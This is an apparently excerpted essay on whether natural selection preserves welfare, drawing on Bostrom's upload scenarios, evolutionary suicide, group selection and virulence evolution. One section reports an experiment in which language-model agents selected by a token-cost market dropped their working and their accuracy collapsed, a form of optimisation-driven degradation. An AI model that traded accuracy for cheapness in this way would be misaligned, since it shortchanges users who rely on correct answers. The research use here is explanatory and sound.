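Browning and Veit illustrate this with the Atlantic cod, which can produce two million eggs, of which on average two survive to adulthood. Suppose that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that the hatchlings have a tenth of an adult's sentience, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. Together they would experience the equivalent of 2.3 days of extreme suffering in an adult. If the two surviving adults lived for 16 years, with positive welfare on average a thousandth as intense as that suffering, their welfare would outweigh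 it about five times over. (Browning and Veit write "over 8x", but their figures give five.) If the adults' average welfare were ten times lower, however, the suffering would be greater. Nobody has measured the adults' average welfare, so premise 1, that the record so far is good, is unproven for nearly all the animals that have ever lived.

A simpler example of Ng's still holds after the correction. Suppose an animal has a lifetime welfare of 2 if it lives to breed and −1 if it dies young. Ten offspring, three of which survive to breed, then have a total welfare of −1, while five offspring, two of which survive, have a total of +1. Selection still favours the larger families. If both types start equally common, the large-family type makes up 88 per cent of the population after five generations.

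Ng's numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern behind them. According to *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* (2024), reducing birth rates in wild populations has increased survival. There is also some evidence of better body condition in horses, rabbits and white-tailed deer.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

For humans, the record of the past few centuries is much better, and Bostrom asks whether the things that make it good would survive further selection. He describes two futures in which they don't. Both involve uploading, a hypothetical technology for copying a human mind into a computer.

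In Nick Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded human minds make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules that work with other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module, then later a language module, and then an executive module that manages its affairs according to its goals. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. In the end there may be enormous wealth and intelligence but nobody who is conscious. People generally value companies and states only for what they do for conscious beings, and by that standard such an economy would be worthless.

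No one knows whether efficient minds need consciousness. Bostrom admits that modules might work well only in combinations that resemble a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a skill or exchange large amounts of data.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but have little left to enjoy. Humour, love, games and music appeal to people because a taste for them was adaptive in the past. If the fittest activity in future is repetitive work that makes tiny improvements to some measure of output, selection will favour those who do nothing else.

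Bostrom argues that today's comfort, after two centuries of rising living standards, reflects a temporary evolutionary disequilibrium, so it isn't evidence that selection favors welfare. Human desires suit conditions that no longer exist, and selection hasn't caught up. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly any men do, because selection gave people desires for sex and for raising children, which used to be enough to produce children, but no great desire for offspring as such. Couples in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could support. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population.

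If technology and society stood still for long enough, selection would probably favour people who want large families or dislike birth control. Culture could produce the same result sooner. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Human population growth is slowed by the 15 or so years a child takes to mature, but an uploaded mind could copy itself almost at once. A population that doubles every week grows a thousandfold in ten weeks, and no economy could grow that fast. Without limits on copying, average income would fall to about the cost of keeping a copy running.

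The slow version of this argument is plausible. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations, so today's low birth rates are weak evidence about the long run. The fast version requires uploads, or something else that copies itself as easily.

Disequilibrium can't explain everything people do for fun, since their ancestors danced and joked long before modern comforts. Biologists explain some such behaviour as costly signalling, in which an animal proves a hidden quality through a trait or behaviour that is hard to fake. Peahens find extravagant tails attractive because only a fit peacock can grow and carry one. If play, art and perhaps even consciousness work in this way, they might survive wherever minds need to impress one another.

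Bostrom gives three answers. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Future minds may also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank already checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging him by his watch. And a signal can require sacrifice without being valuable in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and gang members show their toughness through violence. This last answer seems the strongest because it holds even if signalling lasts forever, since selection would keep the displays that work whether or not anyone enjoys them.

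### A market that selected for wrong answers

Both scenarios assume that competition for one thing can eliminate something else that nobody meant to remove. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) reports a small example of this with large language models.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round they all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent.

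The population therefore met Lewontin's three conditions. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't plan for the market.

In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and had to answer four out of five questions correctly to break even. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token of output (a token is a word or part of one). Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, but agents saved money by skipping them. By the final rounds, prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and those in the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

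Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though the increase was not statistically significant. The model may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. In the Price equation, that tendency belongs to the second term, imperfect inheritance.

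The neutral runs are the fairer comparison. Accuracy ended 27 percentage points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, compared with an apparent gain of 57 points. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points lower than in the neutral runs, though the apparent loss was only 27. Both differences from the neutral runs were statistically significant.

The task and the market were both very simple. Real customers could check a sum in seconds and would stop paying for wrong answers. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and the researchers used only one model and adjusted some settings after a pilot. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that longer working makes models more accurate. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82. Accuracy measures how useful an agent is to customers and doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

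The experiment is good evidence that selection can ruin a trait the market doesn't reward, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The same correlation could also help, since a market that paid for longer answers might have produced accurate agents by accident. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do badly in many fields where customers verify the work, but in other fields customers can't or don't check.

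### When selection favours cooperation

The optimist's best reply is that selection also produced sympathy, parental love and cooperation. This is true, and biologists know a good deal about when selection favors these traits.

One condition is kinship. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping a relative when

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper in offspring, $b$ the benefit to the relative, and $r$ their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Help that costs one offspring can therefore spread if it gives a full sibling more than two. Among Belding's ground squirrels, for example, females with close relatives nearby are more likely to give alarm calls when a predator approaches.

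Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that unrelated animals can gain from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that an animal loses 1 by helping, its partner gains 3, and each animal stops helping a partner that cheats. Two helpers then gain 2 each per meeting, while a cheat gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of meeting again is always one half, the pair can expect two meetings, so helping brings 4 and cheating brings 3. If the chance is one fifth, helping brings only 2.5, less than cheating. In general, helping can last if the chance of another meeting times the partner's gain exceeds the helper's loss. But a lone helper among cheats loses, so helping also needs a way to get started.

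Partner choice can work too. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other fish, known as clients, but they prefer to bite off the mucus that protects the clients' skin. The biologist Redouan Bshary found that clients that can reach several cleaners switch to another after bad service, and that cleaners serve these clients before those with no alternative.

These conditions are common and explain much of what is good in nature and human society. But selection of this kind offers little protection to a stranger who is unrelated, won't return and has nothing to offer. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. Whether cooperation increases may depend on which agents are involved, even when the rules are the same. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which language-model agents played a game of giving over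 ten generations and the more successful half survived each one. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

Human sympathy often reaches beyond these limits, as when people give money anonymously to strangers abroad or campaign for farm animals. Some of this may earn them a good reputation, which makes it a form of partner choice. The rest may be another case of disequilibrium, in which feelings that evolved among relatives and neighbours now respond to any suffering people can see. If so, further selection could weaken the sympathy that optimists have most reason to admire.

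## How selection can favour traits that destroy a population

Natural selection doesn't ensure that a population survives, because it favours traits by their relative fitness, which can be high even while the population shrinks. Suppose that half of a population of 100 carry a trait, and that carriers leave 0.9 offspring each while the others leave 0.6. The next generation has 75 members, of whom 45 are carriers. The trait's share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, while the population has shrunk by a quarter.

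Either a drought or the trait itself could explain that decline. Let $p$ be the share of carriers, and suppose that each non-carrier leaves $1-0.8p$ offspring and each carrier leaves 50 per cent more than that. Without carriers, the population holds steady. When half are carriers, non-carriers leave 0.6 offspring each and carriers leave 0.9, as before. Over the next five generations, the population falls from 100 to 75, 51, 30, 16 and 8, while the share of carriers rises from 50 to 88 per cent because they out-reproduce non-carriers in every generation.

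Biologists call the result evolutionary suicide, the extinction of a population caused by a trait that selection favoured within it. My arithmetic leaves out the extra food and space that survivors usually have when numbers fall. The population goes extinct only if this relief comes too late.

### Overusing a shared resource

Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, quote this line before presenting a model in which it fails. Consumers at density $C$ live on a resource at density $N$, such as a prey animal, and harvest it with intensity $s$. With the parameter values that the two authors chose, the densities change as follows:

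$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(\frac{18N}{1+N} - 1 - 8N\right) - sNC,$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = 0.9\,sNC - (0.1 + 6C)\,C.$$

The bracket in the first line is the resource's births minus its deaths. Births per head drop when the resource is scarce, for instance because mates are hard to find. Ecologists call this drop an Allee effect. Without harvesting, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if its density falls below 1/8. Consumers turn nine tenths of what they harvest into offspring, and they die faster when crowded.

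A rare mutant that harvests with intensity $s'$ grows at the rate $0.9s'N - 0.1 - 6C$. In a settled population the ordinary consumers' growth rate is zero, so any mutant that harvests a little more than they do will spread, however depleted the resource already is. Solving the equations for a range of intensities gives these densities:

| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
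| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 4.29 | 0 | 0 |

As consumption intensity rises to about 3, the consumer population grows, so the trait looks successful if judged by population size. Beyond that the population shrinks, but selection still favours greater intensity. Just above 4.28, the resource can no longer replace what the consumers take, and both die out.

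Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, start from the earlier finding that selection can drive a population extinct only if its numbers drop abruptly at the end. If numbers dwindled smoothly to zero, the last consumers would be living in almost untouched surroundings, where a type that can barely sustain itself loses to one that grows well. Selection would then move the population away from extinction.

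A population can die out even when selection steadily maximises a fixed quantity. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed this by removing the crowding term, so that the consumer that can live on the least resource always wins. The population still died out, at an intensity of about 0.224. This time the densities began to swing up and down, until a swing took the resource too low to recover. The winning consumer needed less of the resource than any other, but it had depleted the resource below even that level. A wildlife manager who watched only for a gradual decline would miss the danger, because the warning sign here is wider fluctuation.

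Evolutionary suicide happens easily in models, yet many species survive. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that this is because harvesting usually has drawbacks that the model leaves out, and because organisms can often move away from a ruined patch. They add that evolutionary suicide may be common, since fossils show that countless species died out but seldom show why. There is little evidence either way. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* (2019), the phenomenon appears in many kinds of ecological model but has had little attention from empirical researchers.

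Partial damage is much easier to find. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, distinguish "collapsing" tragedies, in which competition destroys the shared resource, from "component" tragedies, in which it only makes everyone worse off. Tree height is a component tragedy. A forest of short plants would get the same light and could put more into seeds, but a short plant among tall ones is shaded, so they all grow trunks. Conflict within a bee colony can lead to either kind of tragedy. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is good for the colony, but the colony survives. Cape honey bee workers can stop helping and lay their own eggs, and then the colony collapses.

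### Bacteria that ruin themselves

The best-known experiment on populations that drive themselves extinct uses *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some of them become hardy spores. Some mutants, called cheats, make few or no spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with ordinary cells. In *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheats with ordinary cells, starved them, let the surviving spores germinate and grow, and repeated the cycle.

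The outcome depended on the strain. Some cheats became common and did little harm, some persisted only after the whole population had crashed, and others died out and left the cooperators behind. In the worst cases the whole population died, because the cheats had displaced the cells they needed to make spores.

These extinctions were real, but they happened in flasks, with strains the researchers had chosen for the purpose. Two later findings suggest that such extinctions are less likely in nature. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reports that cheating depends on what the cells ate before they starved, and that a diet of poor prey may reduce or prevent it. Standard laboratory cultures are rich in nutrients, so they may exaggerate the problem. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which long exposure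 to cheats led to a cooperative strain that suppresses them, probably with a toxin.

Cheats can also weaken a population without visibly shrinking it. Some yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sugar for themselves and their neighbours, while cheats use the broken-down sugar without making the enzyme. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial populations* followed hundreds of such cultures for 50 to 100 generations. The cheats hardly changed a culture's stable size, but they made it less resilient. This may be the more worrying result for anyone who wants to infer safety from a healthy-looking population.

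Bacteria can destroy themselves even without cheats. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1 per cent glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells. When they added enough buffer (a chemical that steadies the pH), the bacteria lived.

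Slowing the bacteria's growth could also save the population. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt kept the bacteria alive, and so did less sugar. At an intermediate level of buffer, small starting populations survived the day and large ones died, so numbers swung between high and low when the researchers moved a sample to fresh medium each day.

Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 strains from soil, picked those that changed the pH most, and reported results for 21. Five of them died in weakly buffered medium but grew in strongly buffered medium. Because the 21 were chosen as the strains most likely to show the effect, we can't infer from them how common it is among soil bacteria. The experiment also did not show that selection produced the behaviour. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that it did, because a cell gains by eating glucose quickly while its neighbours share the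 acid. This is plausible, and a competition between fast and slow eaters could test it.

### Selection at several levels

In the cases so far, a trait helps an individual but harms its population. The same conflict can arise between a gene and the organism that carries it. In 1967 Hamilton analysed a Y chromosome that gets into all of a male's working sperm instead of half. Such a male has only sons, and they all inherit the chromosome. Since an ordinary male has half as many sons, the chromosome's ratio to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles every generation. If one male in 1,000 carries it at first, about half do after ten generations. After 15, only 1.5 per cent of births are female and the population is close to extinction.

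Selection on the other chromosomes usually prevents this. When daughters are scarce they have more offspring than sons do, so a gene that suppresses the rogue Y and restores daughters will spread, though it has to spread before the females run out. Rankin and colleagues list conflicts between sex chromosomes among those that the rest of the genome normally keeps in check.

Selection can also act at levels above the individual, such as the group. Suppose each member of a group leaves one offspring plus five times the group's share of cooperators, except that cooperators leave one fewer. Take two groups of 100, one with 80 per cent cooperators and the other with 20 per cent. In the first group, cooperators leave 4 offspring each and the others leave 5. In the second, they leave 1 and 2. The share of cooperators falls within each group, from 80 to 76 per cent in the first and from 20 to 11 per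 cent in the second. But across both groups it rises from 50 to 57 per cent, because the first group produces more than twice as many offspring as the second.

If both groups had started with 50 per cent cooperators, the overall share would have fallen to 42 per cent. Selection between groups therefore depends on cooperators being clustered, and that clustering has to be renewed, because non-cooperators eventually take over any group that stays closed. Families renew it automatically, which is why biologists can often describe the same case as either kin selection or group selection. Some of their long dispute over the two is therefore about terminology.

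The remaining disagreement is about group selection in nature. In the early 1960s some biologists proposed that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. George Williams and others replied that selection within groups would normally overwhelm selection between them, because groups die out slowly and migrants keep mixing them. The laboratory evidence is more favourable to group selection. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that every one had found an effect.

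Goodnight's teacher Michael Wade had done the first of these experiments in the 1970s with flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and pupae. For *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade started each population with 16 beetles and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next round from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor. Population sizes in the treatments diverged widely within three or four rounds, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. Numbers also fell in the control populations, where Wade had not selected between groups.

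Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeders usually try to raise egg production by selecting the hens that lay the most, but a hen may lay well because she bullies the others. The poultry geneticist William Muir told The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, that output gained by "fighting and getting a greater share of the resource" can lower the whole flock's output.

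In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected whole families (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, close to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens caged alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of this increase came from hens living longer. Average survival doubled from 169 days to 348, while the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

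Some of the improvement between generations could have come from better conditions in later years. The unselected hens lived alone, so comparing them with hens in shared cages can't rule this out. But James Craig and Muir also compared the selected line with unselected and commercial birds in shared cages, and the selected hens again died much less often.

Selection quickly made these hens safer and more productive, which is good evidence that it doesn't always ruin the common good. But Muir chose the cage as the unit of selection, kept families together and counted the eggs. Nobody does this in the wild, where selection favours peaceful neighbours only if quarrelsome groups fail often enough and migrants don't spread the quarrelsome genes in the meantime.

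### Harm that comes late and seldom

Even a group that bears all the costs of its own traits may not bear them soon enough. Take a trait with a 1 per cent advantage that one individual in 10,000 carries. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the number of generations until 99 per cent carry it is

$$\frac{\ln(99 \times 9{,}999)}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390.$$

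Suppose the trait also causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 generations on average. Even if the full risk applies while carriers are still rare, the trait has an 87 per cent chance of becoming established before the first catastrophe. The 1,390 generations this takes would last less than three weeks in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and about 35,000 years in humans.

The trait is also hard for selection to remove after a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe spares every non-carrier and kills all but one in a million carriers. The trait then returns to its starting frequency of about one in 10,000. It needs another 1,390 generations to recover, and on average the next catastrophe is still more than 8,000 generations away. To get rid of the trait, a catastrophe would have to kill practically all the carriers but leave some non-carriers alive, since selection cannot act on an extinct population.

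(A single new mutation is less certain to get going. By the rule of thumb that Yudkowsky gives in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, its chance of spreading through the population is about twice its advantage, so 98 in 100 such mutations disappear by luck. That luck has nothing to do with the catastrophe.)

Selection can favour the long term, though Ronn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, comes close to arguing that it always favours the short term. He describes natural selection as putting immediate survival and reproduction ahead of long-term, global outcomes, and he traces arms races and overfishing to it. But many desert plants leave part of their seed dormant in the ground each year, which reduces their reproduction in any year with rain. Suppose that a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that one year in five is dry. A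 plant line whose seeds all sprout dies out in the first dry year. A line that keeps half its seeds dormant multiplies by 2.5 in wet years and by 0.5 in dry ones, so it grows by an average of about 81 per cent a year.

Selection can produce this kind of insurance because droughts are frequent and because cautious lines survive them while reckless lines don't. The time horizon of selection is how far ahead a trait's consequences can lie and still affect whether selection favours it. This horizon therefore depends on how often the harm returns and on whether it falls mainly on the trait's carriers, rather than being a fixed number of years. Selection doesn't produce insurance against a rare disaster that kills everyone, because the disaster seldom returns and it kills cautious and reckless lines alike.

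### Selection between species

Extinction can be a form of selection if there are many species and only some die out. If a trait makes species more likely to go extinct, species without it will be more common in the long run. This idea is less disputed than group selection. According to a comment on *group selection update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this is because migrants carry genes between groups and blur the differences, but there is little or no gene flow between species.

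Self-fertilisation is the best-studied case. A plant that cannot fertilise itself passes on one set of genes through its own seeds and, on average, one more through pollen that fertilises other plants. A self-fertilising plant passes on two sets through its own seeds and can still pass on a third through pollen. This gives it a 50 per cent advantage unless inbred seedlings do badly. Many species have lost the mechanism that blocked their own pollen.

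In *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility* (2010), Emma Goldberg and colleagues studied the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes, potatoes and tobacco. They estimated that lineages whose plants still block their own pollen have a significantly higher rate of new species minus extinctions than lineages whose plants don't. Individual plants keep losing the mechanism, but it persists in the family because the lineages that lose it leave fewer descendant species.

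The inference rests on a statistical model of the family tree. In 2015 Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky showed that models of this type often produce false evidence that a trait affects the formation of species. The nightshade result still fits what biologists would expect, because inbred plants have less genetic variety to draw on when conditions change. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) lists other traits that researchers have suspected of helping individuals but harming species, including large bodies in mammals and asexual reproduction in animals.

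Rankin and colleagues think that living species may have built-in safeguards against cheats because species without them went extinct. In social amoebas, for example, certain cheating mutations also prevent the cheat from forming spores, so the mutations can't spread. Such safeguards would count as protection that selection has provided, but they protect against the kinds of cheating that arose most often in the past. A species may have no safeguard against a new kind.

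Selection among species is also extremely slow. A species commonly lasts a million years or more, so an annual plant may go through a million rounds of selection among individuals before it goes extinct. Selection among species also never helps the species that evolved the harmful trait, because it works through the survival of others. That does little good when the species has no close relatives left or causes the others to go extinct too.

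### Will selection favour patience?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), argue that competition will eventually select for patient agents, those that give up rewards now for more influence later. If such agents came to control most resources, the world would be run by people or institutions that care about the distant future.

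Compound growth favours patient investors. Suppose a patient fund owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvests its whole return of 5 per cent a year, while everyone else spends part of their return, so their wealth grows by 3 per cent. If nothing interferes, the fund will own half of the world's wealth after about 240 years, even if nobody is persuaded that patience is a virtue.

However, patience benefits only those who can keep what they save. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, a consumer that spares the resource leaves it for the others, no matter how far ahead that consumer looks. Patience benefits the owner of a private forest but not the captain of one boat in an open fishery. Even secure property may not stay secure once it grows large. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate for the lifetimes of his sons and grandsons.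 Parliament was alarmed by how big it might become and restricted such trusts in 1800. By the time the heirs received the money in 1859, lawsuits and poor management had used up most of the growth.

Thellusson's will also shows why selection needs heredity. A patient founder has to pass on patience along with the money, but heirs and trustees may not be patient themselves. If a trustee in any generation decides to spend the capital, the fund's earlier restraint will only have increased the amount spent.

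Patience wouldn't automatically protect against shared catastrophes either. If a fund that owns 1 per cent of the world pays to prevent one, it gets 1 per cent of the benefit, and its impatient rivals get the other 99 per cent free. Yudkowsky's Frodo gene has the same problem, because its carrier saves everyone and so gains no advantage over them. An owner of half the world would have a much stronger reason to pay, but patient agents would own that much only after they had already won. Patience also doesn't make an agent kind, since a dictator who wants to rule for a thousand years is patient too.

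I still expect some selection for long-term thinking wherever property is safe and institutions last, and Hanson and Christiano may well be right about its direction. But this selection is slow. At a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving the 240 years until the patient fund owns half the world is about 9 per cent.

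## Whether diseases evolve to become mild

A parasite that kills its host usually loses its food supply and its means of spreading, so for much of the twentieth century many doctors and biologists expected parasites to become harmless given enough time to adapt. This optimistic forecast is easier to test than most, because viruses evolve within years and researchers can count how many hosts a virus kills.

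The idea goes back to the American pathologist Theobald Smith, who argued in the early 1900s that selection works against strains that kill their hosts. It became known as the law of declining virulence (virulence is the harm an infection does to its host). *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* notes that Smith's own theory was more complex than the usual version. In *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, Anderson and May (1982) complained that most textbooks backed the idea with "unsupported statements". Specialists had dropped it by the time Ebert and Bull published *The evolution and expression of virulence* (2008).

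People outside the field still use weaker versions of the law. In July 2026 the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who argues that today's AI systems have no selfish drives, cited some precedents to reassure people who worry about evolving AI. He wrote in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, viruses often become less lethal, and arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. Still, he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. His claim about viruses could be true even though the law is wrong, but how reassuring it is depends on when and why they become less lethal.

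### The trade-off model

Epidemiologists measure a parasite's success by $R_0$, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is susceptible. In a simple model,

$$R_0 = \frac{bN}{m+a+g},$$

where $b$ is the rate of transmission to each susceptible host, $N$ the number of hosts, $m$ the death rate from other causes, $a$ the extra death rate from the disease, and $g$ the recovery rate. An infection ends when the host dies or recovers, so it lasts $1/(m+a+g)$ days on average, and during each of those days it causes $bN$ new ones. If infection with one strain protects against the others, the strain with the highest $R_0$ eventually wins.

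The law of declining virulence holds if $a$ can fall without affecting anything else, because a lower death rate then always means a longer infection and a higher $R_0$. Anderson and May objected that the death rate, transmission and recovery depend on one another. A parasite that multiplies faster does more damage, but it may also spread more easily or take the immune system longer to clear. If transmission rose in direct proportion to $a$ and recovery stayed the same, selection would make the parasite as deadly as possible.

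Between these extremes, suppose that transmission rises with diminishing returns, as the square root of $a$. Then $R_0$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a}/(m+a+g)$, and it is highest when

$$m+a+g = 2a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a = m+g.$$

The most successful strain therefore kills its hosts as fast as recovery and all other causes of death combined end the infection, so half of all infected hosts die of the disease. A strain that kills either 20 or 80 per cent of them causes 20 per cent fewer new infections than the most successful strain.

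The figure of one half comes from the square root. If transmission rises as $a$ to some power $x$ between 0 and 1, the most successful strain kills a share $x$ of its hosts. The trade-off model can therefore predict a disease that kills 1% of its hosts or one that kills 99%, depending on how steeply transmission rises with damage. A new disease will become milder if it starts above its optimum and deadlier if it starts below.

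The formula also leaves out competition inside the host. When several strains infect the same animal, the one that multiplies fastest can take over even if it kills the animal sooner, much as cheats can spread within a group that they weaken. Ebert and Bull describe experiments in which researchers carried parasites from one host to the next, often by syringe, so that a parasite's spread no longer depended on its host's health. Virulence usually rose, and it could do so even when the researchers were selecting for mildness.

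Evidence for the trade-off between virulence and transmission is patchy. One of the clearest cases is a bacterium that infects water fleas and releases its spores only when the flea dies. It produces the most spores when it kills the flea at an intermediate time. But *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of many experiments that had only nine studies of the relation between virulence and transmission and found no statistically significant relation.

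### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The textbook example of a disease that became milder is the one caused by the myxoma virus in European rabbits. Australian scientists released the virus in 1950 to kill the rabbits, which had overrun the country. It causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it was nearly always fatal in European rabbits. Laboratory rabbits belong to the same species, so researchers could measure how deadly later strains were in animals that had never evolved resistance.

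| Strains collected | Result in laboratory rabbits |
|---|---|
| 1950 (original strain) | 99.8% died |
| Within two years | 90–99% died |
| 1951–1980 | 60–95% died, with most strains |
| 1990s | most strains highly lethal, some faster than the original |
| 2012–2015 | three of the first five strains tested killed every rabbit |

At first the myxoma virus became milder, as Smith would have expected. The original strain killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days, which left mosquitoes little time to pick it up from their skin. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing virulent ones.

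The decline in virulence stopped well before the virus became harmless. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which mosquitoes fed on infected laboratory rabbits. Strains that killed 50 to 70 per cent of the rabbits spread best, while the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled a milder strain. In a later experiment with fleas and wild rabbits, the rabbits that survived were poor sources of infection whichever strain they had. The best sources were rabbits that stayed sick for several weeks and then died.

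The rabbits were evolving too. Researchers caught young rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales after successive outbreaks and infected them all with the same strain. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent.

The trade-off model predicts that a virus will respond to such resistance by becoming deadlier to unprotected hosts. Suppose resistance halves the death rate that any strain causes, without changing how well the strain spreads. Under the square-root rule, the best strain would then kill unprotected hosts twice as fast as the previous best strain did. It would still kill half of the resistant hosts it infects, but it would kill two thirds of those without resistance.

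Something like this seems to have happened in Australia. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most strains from the 1990s caused a collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock, in laboratory rabbits. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) found the same syndrome in strains from 2012 to 2015, though some were much milder than others. British strains had evolved to cause a similar disease with almost none of the same mutations, which suggests that selection rather than chance was responsible.

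Penn State's *Rabbit virus has evolved to become more deadly, new research finds* presented the 2022 results as evidence against the belief that viruses become milder. This is a fair reading, but the headline is true mainly of rabbits without resistance. The 1990s strains killed about half or fewer of the wild rabbits they infected at the time. Kerr and colleagues also doubt that the old and new death rates are comparable, because bacteria that invade the weakened body seem to cause many of the recent deaths. Antibiotics lengthened the average survival of rabbits infected with one 1990s strain from 11.7 days to 16.1, but had made no difference with the original virus.

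### Marek's disease in vaccinated chickens

A vaccine can have the same effect as inherited resistance if it keeps hosts alive without stopping them from spreading the infection. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a herpesvirus infection of chickens, do this. Until the 1950s the disease usually caused mild paralysis. Farmers began vaccinating in 1970, and some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird.

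Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, infected groups of 20 chickens with five strains of virus. Half of the groups were vaccinated. The mildest strain killed 60 per cent of the unvaccinated birds over two months. The two deadliest strains killed all of them within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds mostly survived. They shed less virus each day but kept shedding for weeks, so the total for the deadliest strains rose by several orders of magnitude and exceeded the total for the mildest.

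The team then housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. With either of the two deadliest strains, unvaccinated infected birds died before infecting any of their companions, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, all ten companions caught the virus and died. In another experiment, with commercial broilers, the deadliest strain also spread to vaccinated companions, and vaccination kept these birds infectious for about two weeks longer.

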